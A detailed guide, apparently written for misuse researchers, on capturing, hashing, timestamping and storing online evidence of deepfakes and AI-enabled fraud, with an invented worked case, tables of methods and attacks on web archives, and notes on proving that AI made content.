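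People can develop secondary trauma just from watching disturbing material. Signs include mood swings, nightmares and changes in eating, drinking or sleep. The Protocol suggests working in pairs, partly because colleagues may notice changes that people miss or don't want to admit in themselves. It also recommends warning colleagues before sharing graphic files, using small screens, taking breaks, and not working alone or late at night.

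It also suggests turning the sound off on first viewing, since sound carries much of the emotion. Someone studying a cloned voice will have to listen eventually, but the rest of the team won't.

### What to do with four kinds of content

The table is a starting point for a team's own policy, subject to local law. If a person in a sexual image might be under 18, the last row applies. A sexual fake of a politician counts as an adult intimate image.

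| Content | Save the file? | What to record | Public version | When to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political fake | Usually yes | Post, account, time and relevant comments | Short labelled extract or still | At a set review date, unless a case is open |
| Fraud advertisement | Usually yes, on an isolated computer | Advertisement, advertiser's name and the page it links to; leave out victims' payment details | Still image without a working link | When investigations and claims are over |
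| Adult intimate image | Not by default; only with legal advice and, where possible, the person's consent; otherwise use a custodian | Address, time, description and removal request number | Usually words only | On request, after any pending case |
| Child abuse material | No; stop viewing and report it | Hotline reference, time and brief description; keep the address private | Words only | If software saved it by accident, get urgent legal advice and follow police instructions |

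## Capturing a post, a live stream or a call

A researcher who finds a fake video may have only minutes to copy it. Capture means copying online content and recording where, when and how the copy was made. The Berkeley Protocol, from OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, lists eight things to collect. It describes the full list as best practice and the first three items as a minimum standard for evidence in court, though it notes that standards vary.

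1. Web address: the full address of the post itself, not of the search page that led to it. It helps to prove that the post existed, because other people can look for the same address in web archives, old links and the platform's records.
2. Source code: the HTML, or text from which a browser builds the page. It may contain details that the page doesn't display, such as an account's permanent number, which can tie a post to an account that later changes its name.
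3. Full-page image, with date and time: a picture of the page as the researcher saw it. It helps to show what viewers saw around the video, including any label warning that AI had made it.
4. Embedded media: the video, sound and image files. An analyst looking for signs of AI needs these, and so does anyone who wants to compare two copies.
5. Metadata: upload time, post number, location tag and hashtags. They help to establish when the post appeared and which of several copies came first.
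6. Context: comments, and the uploader's name and profile. Comments from people who believed the video are some evidence of harm, and the profile may offer leads on who was behind it.
7. Collection data: who made the copy, when, from which IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and under which false identity, if any. These let other people judge the capture, and may explain why the page looked different in another country.
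8. Hash value: a hash of each file, which the researcher computes at once, because it can reveal only changes made afterwards.

With a short-lived post, it is better not to work down this list in order. Under the Protocol, investigators take the full-page image first, although it comes third. A sensible procedure for one post would be:

1. Set the computer's clock from an internet time server, log in to a research account, and start software that records the browser session.
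2. Open the post, take the full-page image and copy the address.
3. Play the video to the end, then download the file.
4. Save the source code, metadata, profile and relevant comments.
5. Stop recording, hash every file and write down anything that went wrong.
6. Disconnect from the internet and open the saved copy.

The last step is worth doing because a saved page sometimes loads missing parts from the live site, so it looks complete until the site removes them.

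The Protocol also recommends a technical report for each item. Its template has fields for the software, the time service, the start and end of the collection, a list of the files' hashes, and the hash of that list.

Gisela Pérez de Acha, who has taught open-source reporting at UC Berkeley, argues in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* that it is unreasonable to expect a reporter on deadline to keep a formal chain of custody. She still wants reporters to archive their material carefully. Software can do much of the archiving. In Starling Lab's *Pilot Project on Making Web Preservation Easy for Investigative Journalism* (2025), reporters from the investigative group Airwars bookmarked pages in their browser, and scripts sent the new bookmarks to archiving software. This preserved more than 9,000 web addresses.

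The reporters thought they were investigating the smuggling of luxury cars to Russia, but found a scam that used a deepfaked video of a real car dealer. As their deadline approached, they stopped passing new material to Starling Lab, so the lab didn't preserve what they received in the last days. The lab regards this as a missed opportunity, especially in a story about forgeries.

### What each method keeps

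A screenshot is quick to take but records only how a page looks. *Best Practices for Web Archiving* (Martin and Simon, 2022) describes a case at the International Criminal Court in which the defence objected to photographs from Facebook. The prosecution had only screenshots, which did not record the creation date, the camera used or any editing. The court admitted them anyway, but Martin and Simon warn against relying on low-quality screenshots because judges may later give them little weight.

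Converting a page to PDF also strips its metadata. But a PDF can carry attachments, and Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Perma Tools* describes software that puts a thread's full-size images and main video inside a signed PDF.

A screen recording adds movement, sound and a record of how the researcher reached the post. But it compresses the video again, which may blur details an analyst needs. Downloading the file avoids this, but the file doesn't show which account posted it, so the researcher still needs to capture the page. Platforms also tend to offer a video at several resolutions, so two careful researchers may download files with different hashes. They should note which version they took.

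Web-archive files keep the page and its media together. The standard format, WARC, stores the browser's requests as well as the content returned, according to ISO's *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (2017). A newer format, WACZ, packs WARC files into a ZIP file. The specification from its developer, Webrecorder, also requires an index, a list of pages with times, and a manifest with a hash for each file, while a digital signature is optional.

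One main way to make such a file is with a crawler, a program that fetches pages on its own but often misses interactive features. The other is to record a person browsing, as Webrecorder's original tool did, according to the Library of Congress' *Web Archive Collection Zipped*.

Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Witnessing the web is hard* (2023) describes the lab's own tool, Scoop, which automates a real browser and keeps an unaltered copy of what the server sends. Scoop can also save the site's security certificates, which help confirm that the page came from the site in the address bar.

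WARC files contain the browser's requests, so a recording of a logged-in session may include login cookies. Someone who receives the file might be able to use the account. This is another reason to record from a research account and to log out of it afterwards.

An automated tool is more practical for large numbers of posts. *Auto Archiver*, a guide from the investigative group Bellingcat, describes the group's free software for this. The user pastes addresses into a spreadsheet, and the software chooses a method for each platform and saves the media. It can also add screenshots, hashes and timestamps. If its main method fails, it sends the address to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection. The copy there may lack the video, so Bellingcat advises users to check that important videos were saved.

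This fallback is on by default. A team that handles sensitive material should turn it off, or the software may create a public copy of something the team wanted to restrict.

A public archive's copy of an ordinary public post is useful because the researcher doesn't control it, so a sceptic can't easily accuse her of altering it. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype with a similar advantage. When a researcher captures a page, several institutions capture the same address at the same moment on their own computers. If a pop-up banner covers part of one copy, the others can show what was underneath.

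| Method | Keeps | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Appearance of the page | Sound, movement, source code and most metadata |
| Screen recording | Movement, sound and the route to the post | The platform's own video file and the source code |
| Direct download | The best available media file | The page and account around it |
| Recorded browser session (WARC or WACZ) | Page, media and server responses | Anything the browser didn't load |
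| Automated tool | Many posts quickly, with hashes and times | Often stories, streams and pages behind a login |
| Public archive | A copy outside the researcher's control | Most pages behind a login, and many videos |

For one important post, it is worth combining a recorded session, a direct download and a short screen recording.

### Stories, streams and personalised content

Expiring stories usually require a login, and Bellingcat warns that its tool may not capture them completely. A researcher should play and save an important story by hand. On some platforms the poster can see who has viewed a story, and some apps alert the poster when someone takes a screenshot. A researcher who uses a personal account may therefore reveal her identity to the poster.

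The researcher should start recording a live stream immediately, even if she has missed the beginning. Some players allow viewers to rewind, so a colleague can save the earlier part while she continues. The recording should include the chat and the viewer count, since a later replay may lack both. If the platform publishes a replay, she should save that too, because the poster may have cut it.

Pages that regularly replace their content need scheduled captures. In the car investigation, Starling Lab monitored border webcams that replaced their images about every ten minutes. It collected about 3,800 photographs over a month and a half, but the team never found the trucks it was looking for.

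A personalised feed has no single correct version. Walsh (2024) describes how Webrecorder's tools can capture such feeds by saving a browser's state, including its logins. The researcher should also record the account's age, location and language, and which accounts it follows, because these may affect what the feed shows. The capture can show that the platform displayed a fake to this account at this time, but not how many other people saw it. Simultaneous captures by other institutions help less here, since their feeds would be different.

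Targeted advertisements are even harder to capture. Reloading the page may replace the advertisement, so it is best to have a screen recording already running. The researcher can then open the panel that explains why the advertisement appeared, note the advertiser's name and follow the link on an isolated computer. Fraudsters sometimes show a harmless page to visitors they suspect of being investigators, so the researcher may not see the page that victims saw.

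The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep each advertisement in a public library for a year after it last appeared. But if a platform removes an advertisement as illegal or against its rules, the library must leave out the content and the names of the advertiser and the payer. A researcher who looks up a deepfake advertisement after the platform has removed it may therefore find little of use.

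In a closed group, the best source is usually an existing member, who can scroll through the conversation while recording the screen and then export the chat if the app allows it. The team should log who made the copy and how that person joined the group. The recording may show other members' names and phone numbers, so the team should restrict access to it.

### Calls and chatbot conversations

Most people who receive a call in a cloned voice have no recorder running. If recording is lawful, the phone's own recorder is usually better than a second phone held near the speaker, because the second phone also picks up room noise. Many phone connections drop the highest frequencies of a voice, so either recording may lack clues that an analyst could find in a studio-quality file. Voicemails and voice messages are more useful because they already exist as files. Some banks and businesses also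 record their calls.

If there is no recording, the victim should write down what the caller said as soon as possible, before discussing it with anyone else. A picture of the call log can help show when the call took place and how long it lasted, but it is weak evidence of who called, because callers can fake the number that appears. Fraudsters often ring again, so the victim can prepare to record the next call.

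A fraudster who hosts a video call may have disabled the service's recording function. A screen recorder can still work, but on some devices it leaves out the sound, so anyone expecting a suspicious call should test it first. The invitation, meeting number, participant list and text chat are also worth saving. The recording will show what the victim saw, including any flaws caused by the connection.

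A conversation may be evidence that a chatbot gave someone harmful advice or helped to make a fake. Entering the same prompt again often produces a different answer, so a researcher can't rely on repeating the conversation. She needs the whole conversation, because each answer may depend on what came before. She should also record the product and model, the date, any uploaded files, and any standing instructions or memories the user has given the chatbot.

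A screenshot of a chat is as easy to fake as one of a post. A link that the user shares from the chatbot company's site is better evidence, because the company's server supplies the text. The researcher should capture the linked page promptly, because the user can delete it. The user can often download their account data too, which may include the time of each message and the model that answered.

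### How captures go wrong

The most common serious failure is probably a missing or incomplete video. The saved page looks normal, but the player shows a still picture, or the video stops early. A recorder saves only what the browser loads, and Archive-It, a web archiving service, lists media that requires a click on "play" as content that may need special treatment.

Size and time limits can also cut a capture short. In 2023 Harvard's Perma.cc service stopped capturing after 200 megabytes, a limit that a video at four megabits a second would reach in under seven minutes. Bellingcat's *WACZ Enricher (and Extractor)* gives settings that include a 120-second limit. The simplest check is to play the saved video offline and compare its length with the original.

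If the site blocks the software, the screenshot may show a login form or a CAPTCHA. This is easy to overlook in a folder of 500 captures, but a group of files of almost the same size is a warning sign. Bellingcat's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests logging in, updating the software, or waiting a day or two in case the site loosens its restrictions. If a story will disappear before then, the researcher should open it in an ordinary browser and save it by hand.

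A wrong clock is easiest to notice when the capture appears to predate the upload. The server responses in a WARC file may reveal smaller errors, because they normally include the server's own time. An error of exactly one hour usually comes from a time zone or daylight saving. Recording all times in UTC avoids most of this confusion. If the clock was wrong, the researcher should note by how much and leave the original files unchanged.

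Archived pages can also mix old and new elements, because archives often collect the parts of a page at different times but show one date for the whole page. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) found many pages whose parts had been collected more than a year apart.

*Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) describes a less visible version of the problem on CNN's home page. The browser loaded the top story from a separate data file, so the Wayback Machine could combine a page from one date with a headline from another. The archive's "About this capture" panel lists capture times for the parts of a page, but it left out data files like this one.

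An archived profile could show a deepfake beside a name or follower count from another month, because web archives may save the parts of a page at different times. A misuse researcher should compare the dates of the parts and look for a second capture from about the same time. Recording a browser session largely avoids the problem because all the parts load within minutes of each other.

Platforms commonly compress uploaded videos and remove embedded data, such as the camera model or a provenance record, which describes how someone made and edited a file. A downloaded video may therefore lack data that the original had. To find that data, the researcher can look for someone who received the file before it went online.

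### Two logs for the invented case

The table shows two captures of the fake video of the local official. In the first, a researcher finds the story while it is still up. In the second, the story is gone, but a viewer recorded it on a phone and sent the recording to a friend, who forwarded it to her two days later. The fields are based on the Protocol's template, all times are in UTC, and the hashes are shortened.

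| Field | Story still live | Forwarded copy only |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | J. Marsh, laptop 3 | J. Marsh, laptop 3 |
| Start and end | 16 June 2026, 12:41:07 to 12:49:30 | 18 June 2026, 09:15:20 to 09:22:05 |
| Clock | Set from a time server at 12:38 | Set from a time server at 09:10 |
| Connection and identity | 203.0.113.24; research account RA-04 | 203.0.113.24; team's messaging account |
| Web address | Full address, ending in story number 48213377 | None |
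| Source code | story.html | None |
| Full-page image | story.png; account name visible, no AI label | message.png; shows the forwarded message |
| Media | video.mp4; 40.0 seconds, 1080 × 1920 pixels, 25 frames a second | clip.mp4; 38.6 seconds, 480 × 848 pixels, 30 frames a second |
| Metadata | Upload on 16 June at 07:50:12; account number 7750912 | No upload time; file date is 18 June |
| Context | Profile and three latest posts; no public view count | Account name visible in clip; friend says the viewer recorded it "around lunchtime" |
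| Session file | session.wacz; plays to the end offline | None |
| Hashes (SHA-256) | Video 9c41…e07b; hash list 52da…18f3 | Clip b6f0…3a9d; hash list 0e77…c452 |
| Problems | Cookie banner in first image; kept both images | Clip starts in the middle of a word; original length unknown |
| Later checks | Still up at 16:30, gone at 17:00 | Asked the friend to contact the viewer |

The first log supports the claim that this account was showing this video at 12:41 and places its disappearance within half an hour. It doesn't show who ran the account, how many people watched or whether AI made the video.

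The second log can't establish that the account posted the video, because someone could have added the account's name with a video editor. The time is hearsay from the friend. The log also doesn't show when the story disappeared or whether the platform had labelled it as AI-made.

It also can't show that the clip matches the original. Someone may have cut the beginning or replaced the sound earlier, and the hash can reveal only changes made after the morning of 18 June. The clip has about a fifth as many pixels per frame as the first researcher's video. About one frame in six is a repeat, probably because the phone or the app converted 25 frames a second to 30. An analyst who didn't know about the repeated frames might mistake the slight jerks they cause in the official's lip movements for a sign of AI.

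The researcher's best next step is to get the recording from the viewer's phone. The viewer should keep the original and send a copy as a document, because messaging apps usually compress videos. The viewer can also write down when and where they saw the story. A recording from a second, unconnected viewer would also help. The researcher would probably still have to get the exact upload time and the account's number from the platform.

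## Showing that the copy has not changed

In the invented case, J. Marsh opened the fake video of the local official at 12:41 on 16 June and had saved and hashed the files by 12:49. If someone challenges the video two years later, she will have to convince people who have no reason to trust her that the file is still the one she saved. Archivists say a file has fixity if nobody has changed it since a known moment.

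### What a hash can show

SHA-256, a common choice for this work, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Any computer gets the same result from the same file. Changing one pixel of the video would change about half of the bits. A lawyer who receives a copy from Marsh can compute its hash and compare it with the one in Marsh's log.

The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256 so that finding a second file with the same hash would be impractical. Some older functions no longer offer this protection. In 2017, for example, researchers published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash. The Berkeley Protocol, published by OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, advises investigators to follow the current standard when choosing a function. Recording a second hash from an unrelated function such as SHA-3 takes almost no extra work and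 helps if someone finds a weakness in one of them.

A hash reveals only changes made after it was computed, so it doesn't rule out a forged capture. Users can edit how a page appears in their own browser, so a forger could put a false account name above a video, capture the page and hash the result.

A hash also offers little protection if it is stored in the same folder as the file, because anyone who changes the file can replace the hash too. An audit checklist that Aturban, Klein and colleagues cite in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* recommends storing the two separately.

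When a platform recompresses a video, its SHA-256 hash changes completely, even if viewers notice no difference. Perceptual hashes are better for finding such copies. One simple type shrinks a picture to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then records in 64 bits whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two or three bits, while two unrelated pictures would typically differ in about 32. The software reports a match if the difference is below a chosen limit, and it can compare videos frame by frame.

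A perceptual match does not prove that two files are identical. If someone had replaced the sound in the forwarded clip of the official, every frame could still match. A changed word in a caption might also disappear when the software shrinks the picture. Different pictures can match by chance, or because someone designed them to. Marsh can use perceptual hashes to find reposts, but she then needs to watch and listen to both versions.

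### Proving when a file existed

Marsh could have written any date next to the hash in her log. An independent timestamp removes this doubt. The usual method follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001:

1. Marsh's computer sends the hash, but not the file, to a company or institution called a timestamp authority.
2. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the result with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold.
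3. Marsh stores the signed result, or token, with the file.
4. Anyone can later check the signature with the authority's public key, then hash the file and compare.

This takes about a second, and the authority never sees the video. If Marsh gets a token at 12:52, nobody can plausibly accuse her of inventing the video after reading the next day's news, but she could still have made it that morning or years earlier. She could show that the file isn't older than she claims only if it contained something nobody could have known before then, such as a comment about that day's events.

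The method relies on trust in the authority, because a dishonest employee or a thief with the private key could issue backdated tokens. Signature methods can also weaken over the years. Before that happens, an archive that keeps evidence for decades should get a new timestamp that covers both the file and the old token.

A public ledger removes the need to rely on one authority. Many computers hold copies of the ledger, and each block of entries includes the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would mean redoing every later block. Aturban and colleagues describe OriginStamp, a service that collects its users' hashes, combines them into one hash each day and records that hash in a Bitcoin transaction. OpenTimestamps and Chainpoint work on the same principle.

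A daily entry is too imprecise for some purposes. Marsh's 12:52 token could show that she had the video during the nine hours the official's story was online, but an entry at midnight couldn't.

Some ledgers have a single operator. Digital Evidence Toolkit's *Time(stamped), Time(lapsed)* describes a system that recorded web pages in a ledger run by Amazon, which timestamped every entry and revision. The project acknowledged that the ledger covered custody "from the moment of record only". Its users also had to trust Amazon, much as Marsh has to trust a timestamp authority.

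### One published hash for four files

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into a single one, called the root. Suppose that Marsh wants to fix four files, and that their hashes are small numbers instead of 64 characters:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| story.png | 17 |
| story.html | 42 |
| video.mp4 | 8 |
| session.wacz | 63 |

To combine two hashes in this toy version, she multiplies the left one by 10, adds three times the right one, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

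- 17 and 42 give 296, which leaves 5.
- 8 and 63 give 269, which leaves 75.
- 5 and 75 give 275, which leaves 81. This is the root.

She publishes only the root, 81. If someone later edits the video and its hash becomes 9, the second pair gives 85 instead of 75, and the root becomes 14. A change to any of the other files would normally alter the root too. Because this example has only 97 possible results, a forger would need about a hundred attempts to find an edit that still gives 81. A real tree uses SHA-256 at every step, which makes this impractical.

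To prove that the video belongs to the set, Marsh hands over the video and two numbers, 63 and 5. The recipient hashes the video to get 8, combines it with 63 to get 75, and combines 5 with that to get 81. The recipient doesn't need to see the page's source code, which might contain other people's names.

Marsh's log already includes a hash of the list of hashes, which works as well as a Merkle tree for four files. But anyone checking one file against that hash needs the whole list, which would be inconvenient for an archive of a million files. With a Merkle tree, 20 hashes would be enough.

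### Signed web archives

The manifest in Marsh's WACZ file lists the hashes of the files inside, so she or her organisation can vouch for the whole package by signing the manifest's hash. Authsign, a signing tool for Webrecorder's archives, links the signature to an internet domain and adds a timestamp. A reader can then check, for example, that a particular newspaper signed the package by a certain date.

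The signature shows who vouched for the capture, but not that the platform sent the page. A secure connection lets Marsh's browser confirm that it is connected to the platform. But both ends share the keys that protect the data, so the recording doesn't include the platform's signature on the page itself, and someone who controls the browser could forge the content. The best protection is for another person or institution to capture the same page independently while it is still up.

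### Storage and access

The file as first captured is the evidentiary copy, which nobody should alter. Under the Protocol, analysts use a separate working copy, if possible on a separate storage system, and document every change and every copy. If an analyst brightens the video to study the official's mouth, the new version will have a different hash, so the log should give that version's source file, the analyst's name, the time and the settings.

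The Protocol also recommends systems that log users' actions. Automatic logging matters because someone who tampers with a file is unlikely to record it. An administrator may be able to edit both the files and the log, so it is worth getting an outside timestamp for the log's hash every day. Rewriting an old entry would then produce a mismatch with the timestamped hash.

For backups, the Protocol cites IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies, on at least two types of storage, with at least one in a different place. Marsh could use an office server, an external drive in a locked cabinet and encrypted cloud storage in another country. The external drive should normally be disconnected, because an accidental deletion or a virus may reach all three copies if they synchronise automatically.

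Storage media decay, so the Protocol suggests regularly checking the hashes of a random sample of files. This is a reasonable way to detect a failing disk. If 1% of the files in a collection of 10,000 are damaged, a sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Sampling is a poor way to detect tampering, because if someone has altered a single file, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it. A computer that reads 500 megabytes a second can check a terabyte in just over half an hour, so most misuse researchers can check every file.

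If a file fails, Marsh should check the other copies against the timestamped hash, restore one that matches, and log what happened. She should also keep the damaged copy, which may help explain the failure. Converting an old video to a newer format also changes its hash, so she should keep the original alongside the conversion.

### Hashing pages in public archives

Many researchers rely on public archives instead of storing everything themselves. In April 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had fabricated old posts attributed to her blog, either on the blog itself or in the archived copies. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues point out that the denial would have been stronger if an independent service could have confirmed that the pages hadn't changed.

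Outsiders usually can't download the files in which an archive stores a page, so they can hash only what their browser displays, which the archive's software reassembles on each visit. A study in PLOS ONE tested whether such hashes stay the same. In November 2017 the team selected 16,627 archived copies of 3,698 web pages from 17 public archives, captured between 1996 and 2017. Over 14 months they downloaded each copy 39 times with an automated Chrome browser and used Merkle trees to combine the hashes of each copy's parts. They left out archives' banners and anything from the live web because they expected these to change.

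Only 1,920 of the copies, about 12%, gave the same hash on all 39 downloads. Another 2,670, or 16%, gave a new hash every time. About 40% of the copies had changed by the second download.

The most common change was in the set of files that made up the page, often because of scripts. One page, for example, displayed one of three header images at random. The team recorded only one type of change per comparison and looked for this type first, so the study probably understates how common the other types were.

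Sometimes the team's own visit changed the page. When they opened a page with a missing image, the Internet Archive fetched the image from the live web, so the page was more complete the next day. At other times an archive substituted a version of a file from a different date. One archive used an outside service, Cloudflare, which disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Archives also upgraded their software, and four of the 17 moved to new addresses during the study.

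A changed hash is so common that it is almost useless as a warning of tampering, and these results do not show that the archives tampered with anything. The downloads ended in January 2019, so the percentages may differ today, but archives still assemble pages from many parts, and pages still run scripts.

A researcher can hash a WARC or WACZ file she holds in the usual way. If the only surviving copy of a page is in a public archive, she should record a session of herself viewing it, download any video separately, and hash and timestamp both. This preserves a record of what the archive showed her that day. Many archives also offer a "raw" version of a file without the archive's changes, although the study found that some archives altered even those.

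### Attacks on archived pages

Outsiders can sometimes change what an archived page shows without touching the archive's stored files. Aturban and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A script in an archived page may still load content from an address on the live web, so whoever now controls that address can change what visitors see. If the page loaded a deepfake video this way, whoever controlled the address could replace the video years after the capture.

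If the archive never saved one of a page's images, an attacker who owns the original site can also publish a new image at the old address and ask the archive to save it. The archive may then insert this image into the old page. Another attack uses frames, which display one site's content inside another's page. On the live web, browsers stop a frame from altering the page around it, but this protection may fail in an archive because the frame and the page both come from the archive's address.

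Some sites recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page. Malicious code in a page can alter the banner where the archive shows the capture date.

The Internet Archive has fixed some of these problems by telling browsers to load content only from approved addresses, but others remain. A survey of 21 services that redisplay other people's pages, including archives, translation services and privacy tools, found at least one weakness in 18 of them. A researcher can use the browser's network panel to see whether an archived page loads anything from outside the archive, and can compare the page with a copy in another archive.

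### When the archive's operator changes the page

In 2026 Wikipedia's editors found evidence that the operator of the web archive archive.today had altered its pages. In January the site had begun using its visitors' computers to flood a small blog with traffic. The blog's author, Jani Patokallio, had written about the hidden identity of the people behind the archive. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February. On 18 February evidence emerged that some archived pages now showed Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used.

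Two days later the English Wikipedia decided to stop using the archive, remove existing links and eventually block new ones. TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack* quotes the closing statement, which accused the operators of having "altered the content of archived pages, rendering it unreliable". heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reported more than 695,000 links to the archive on around 400,000 pages. The French Wikipedia also blacklisted the site, but an administrator declined to block it across all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion.

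Some editors opposed the decision because archive.today held the only copies of many sources. One argued in the comments below Mitchsavl's report that the known tampering was a single, unusual case. That may be true, but readers cannot easily check the other pages. Another editor pointed to archived links to the altered pages, which others could inspect. Without such copies, the operator could have changed the names back and denied altering them.

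A page on archive.today may provide a useful lead, but incident databases shouldn't rely on it as their only copy. If the original is still online, an editor should save it elsewhere now. The Internet Archive, which has no connection to archive.today, is the obvious alternative, but Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that more news outlets are blocking it. The New York Times and The Guardian had also started blocking it because they were concerned that AI companies might use its copies as training data. These blocks make it harder to find a second independent copy of a news report.

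### How two conflict archives handle custody

The Syrian Archive, founded in 2014, developed tools and procedures for saving social media posts that might be evidence of abuses. *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media* (Kayyali, 2022) describes how the archive's experience informed later work elsewhere. Mnemonic now runs it and three other country archives, for Sudan, Ukraine and Yemen.

According to Rights CoLab, Mnemonic gathers material through its own research and from public submissions. It gives each item a unique digital ID, stores it on secure servers, and makes it available in public databases. People can use the ID to confirm that they are discussing the same item, but it doesn't show that the item is unchanged unless the record also links the ID to a dated hash. Publication provides another check, since anyone who has already downloaded the item can compare their copy with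 a later version. A misuse researcher can publish a political fake to allow this check, but not an intimate image.

Starling Lab, which develops ways to authenticate digital records, relies more heavily on cryptography. It divides its work into capture, storage and verification. Starling Lab's *Creating the First Cryptographic Archive for a War Crimes Investigation* describes how the team used a camera with special firmware from its manufacturer to digitise film slides that the photographer Ron Haviv had taken in Bijeljina, Bosnia. For the wider archive, the lab also used signed web archives, encryption, Bitcoin timestamps and several decentralised storage networks, including Filecoin and Storj.

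In a later project on Christopher Morris's photographs of Panama, Starling Lab gave users a "traffic light" display with three checks. The lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* lists them as integrity (whether the file has changed), identity (who signed it) and time (when someone secured it). The display presents the evidence clearly to people who don't understand cryptography. But a forged capture of the official's story could pass all three checks if the forger signed and timestamped it promptly. Users would still need independent evidence that the account posted the video.

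### Is a public ledger worth the trouble?

Starling Lab argues that decentralised networks are safer than central systems, which it considers easy to manipulate. The Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web has published a similar argument by the lab, that ledgers are a defence against generative AI and disinformation. The foundation has an interest in promoting this argument because it promotes the kind of storage the lab uses.

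The strongest reason to use a ledger is that no single person can quietly backdate or remove an entry. This is valuable if the accused is a government that might pressure a timestamp authority, or if the evidence has to outlast the institutions that collected it. Bitcoin timestamps also rely mainly on hashes, so they might remain valid if the signature method behind an RFC 3161 token failed.

In most cases, though, a dated hash held by an independent party proves as well as a blockchain does that the file existed by a certain time. It is also easier to explain to a judge. Neither method shows that the capture was honest, and neither solves the problem of archived pages that change on every visit. If a page gives 39 different hashes, recording them all permanently won't reveal which one is right. Michael Nelson, who co-wrote the PLOS ONE study, observes that a blockchain seems only at first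 to be a good way to detect tampering with such pages.

For an ordinary political deepfake, an RFC 3161 token and a copy of the hash sent to an unconnected organisation should be enough. Adding a Bitcoin timestamp is cheap and sensible when someone might plausibly accuse both the researcher and the timestamping authority of lying. Storing the file itself on a decentralised network is often a bad idea, because the researcher may be unable to delete every copy if a victim asks.

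| Attack | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged capture | A researcher changes the account name in her browser, then saves and hashes the page | An independent capture of the same post, or the platform's records |
| Backdated file | Someone makes a video on 20 June and sets the file's date to 16 June | The lack of an independent timestamp from before 20 June |
| Later edit | Someone replaces the sound in the stored video in July | A fixity check against the hash timestamped in June |
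| Dishonest custodian | An archive's operator changes a name, replaces the hash and rewrites the log | A copy or dated hash that the operator doesn't control |

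## Establishing that AI made the content

J. Marsh can show that she has the video the account posted on 16 June. But her hashes and timestamps would be just as valid if an impersonator had performed the official's speech in front of an ordinary camera, so she needs other evidence to record the video as AI-made.

A good record specifies which part of the content AI made, such as the voice, the face or the whole scene. Rewald and colleagues distinguish AI-generated evidence, which is entirely synthetic, from AI-modified evidence, such as a grainy picture sharpened with AI. Many harmful fakes are mixtures, such as a real video with a cloned voice. Many phones also use AI to improve ordinary photographs, so "AI altered this picture" can be true of an honest one.

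### Source, file and scene

The Berkeley Protocol divides verification into source analysis, technical analysis and content analysis. All three still help to prove that something is fake, but the researcher looks for different things.

In source analysis, investigators ask who made an item, who posted it first and why. Someone verifying a video of shelling will trust it more if the account has posted from the same town for years. Rewald and colleagues warn that such a history is becoming weaker evidence, because AI can now easily produce a persona with a consistent past. A misuse researcher looks instead for signs of AI generation, such as earlier synthetic clips on the same account or a caption that mentions a generator. She also looks for the first upload, which may have carried a "parody" label that somebody later cropped out.

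Technical analysis covers the file and its metadata. A war-crimes investigator hopes to find a camera model and a plausible recording time, while Marsh looks instead for a signed record from an AI company, a watermark, or a prompt that the generator wrote into the file. She can infer very little from missing camera data, because platforms remove it from genuine videos too.

In content analysis, investigators compare the scene with maps, weather records and other footage. The most valuable find for Marsh would be the original footage used to make the fake. She can run a reverse image search on several frames and look through recordings of the official's public appearances. If she finds a speech from March with the same tie and hand movements but different words, she no longer has to rely on details such as shadows to show that the video is fake.

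Rewald and colleagues suggest reviewing an item's provenance before watching it, because a convincing fake can influence people even after they learn it is fake. Conversely, a misuse researcher who has been told that a video is a deepfake may start finding flaws in it. One precaution is to give the analyst the disputed clip along with several genuine clips of the same person, all compressed to the same quality, without saying which one is disputed.

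### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's admission or generation records | Which tool made the content, and how | People boast or lie; records may belong to another file |
| Genuine footage used in the fake | What somebody changed | An ordinary editor could have changed it |
| Valid watermark or signed provenance record | That a particular company's tool produced or edited the file | The tool may have made only a trivial edit |
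| Physical or factual impossibility | That the scene is false | An actor or ordinary editing can also produce a false scene |
| Expert forensic analysis | Signs of a particular kind of manipulation | Poor copies hide the signs or imitate them |
| Detector score | A reason to look more closely | Frequent errors, usually without an explanation |

This ranking is only a guide. Genuine source footage is better than a clear watermark at showing that someone altered the video, but it may not show how, so the watermark is better evidence of AI. An anonymous user's boast is weaker evidence than a careful expert report.

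An admission is most convincing when it includes details that others can check. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a voice like Joe Biden's. NBC News later reported that Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, said he had made the recording with voice-cloning software and that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid him. Carpenter had messages and payment records to support this. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted orchestrating the message. This evidence made it unnecessary to listen for signs of cloning, such as odd breathing.

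Computer records can show that AI made an image even without a confession. In a trial that began on 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child sexual abuse material and using AI to produce obscene images. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) said that data from the obscene images showed he had used an AI image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors. Investigators also found images he had made with photo editing software. Someone looking only at the pictures might have struggled to tell which ones were made with AI.

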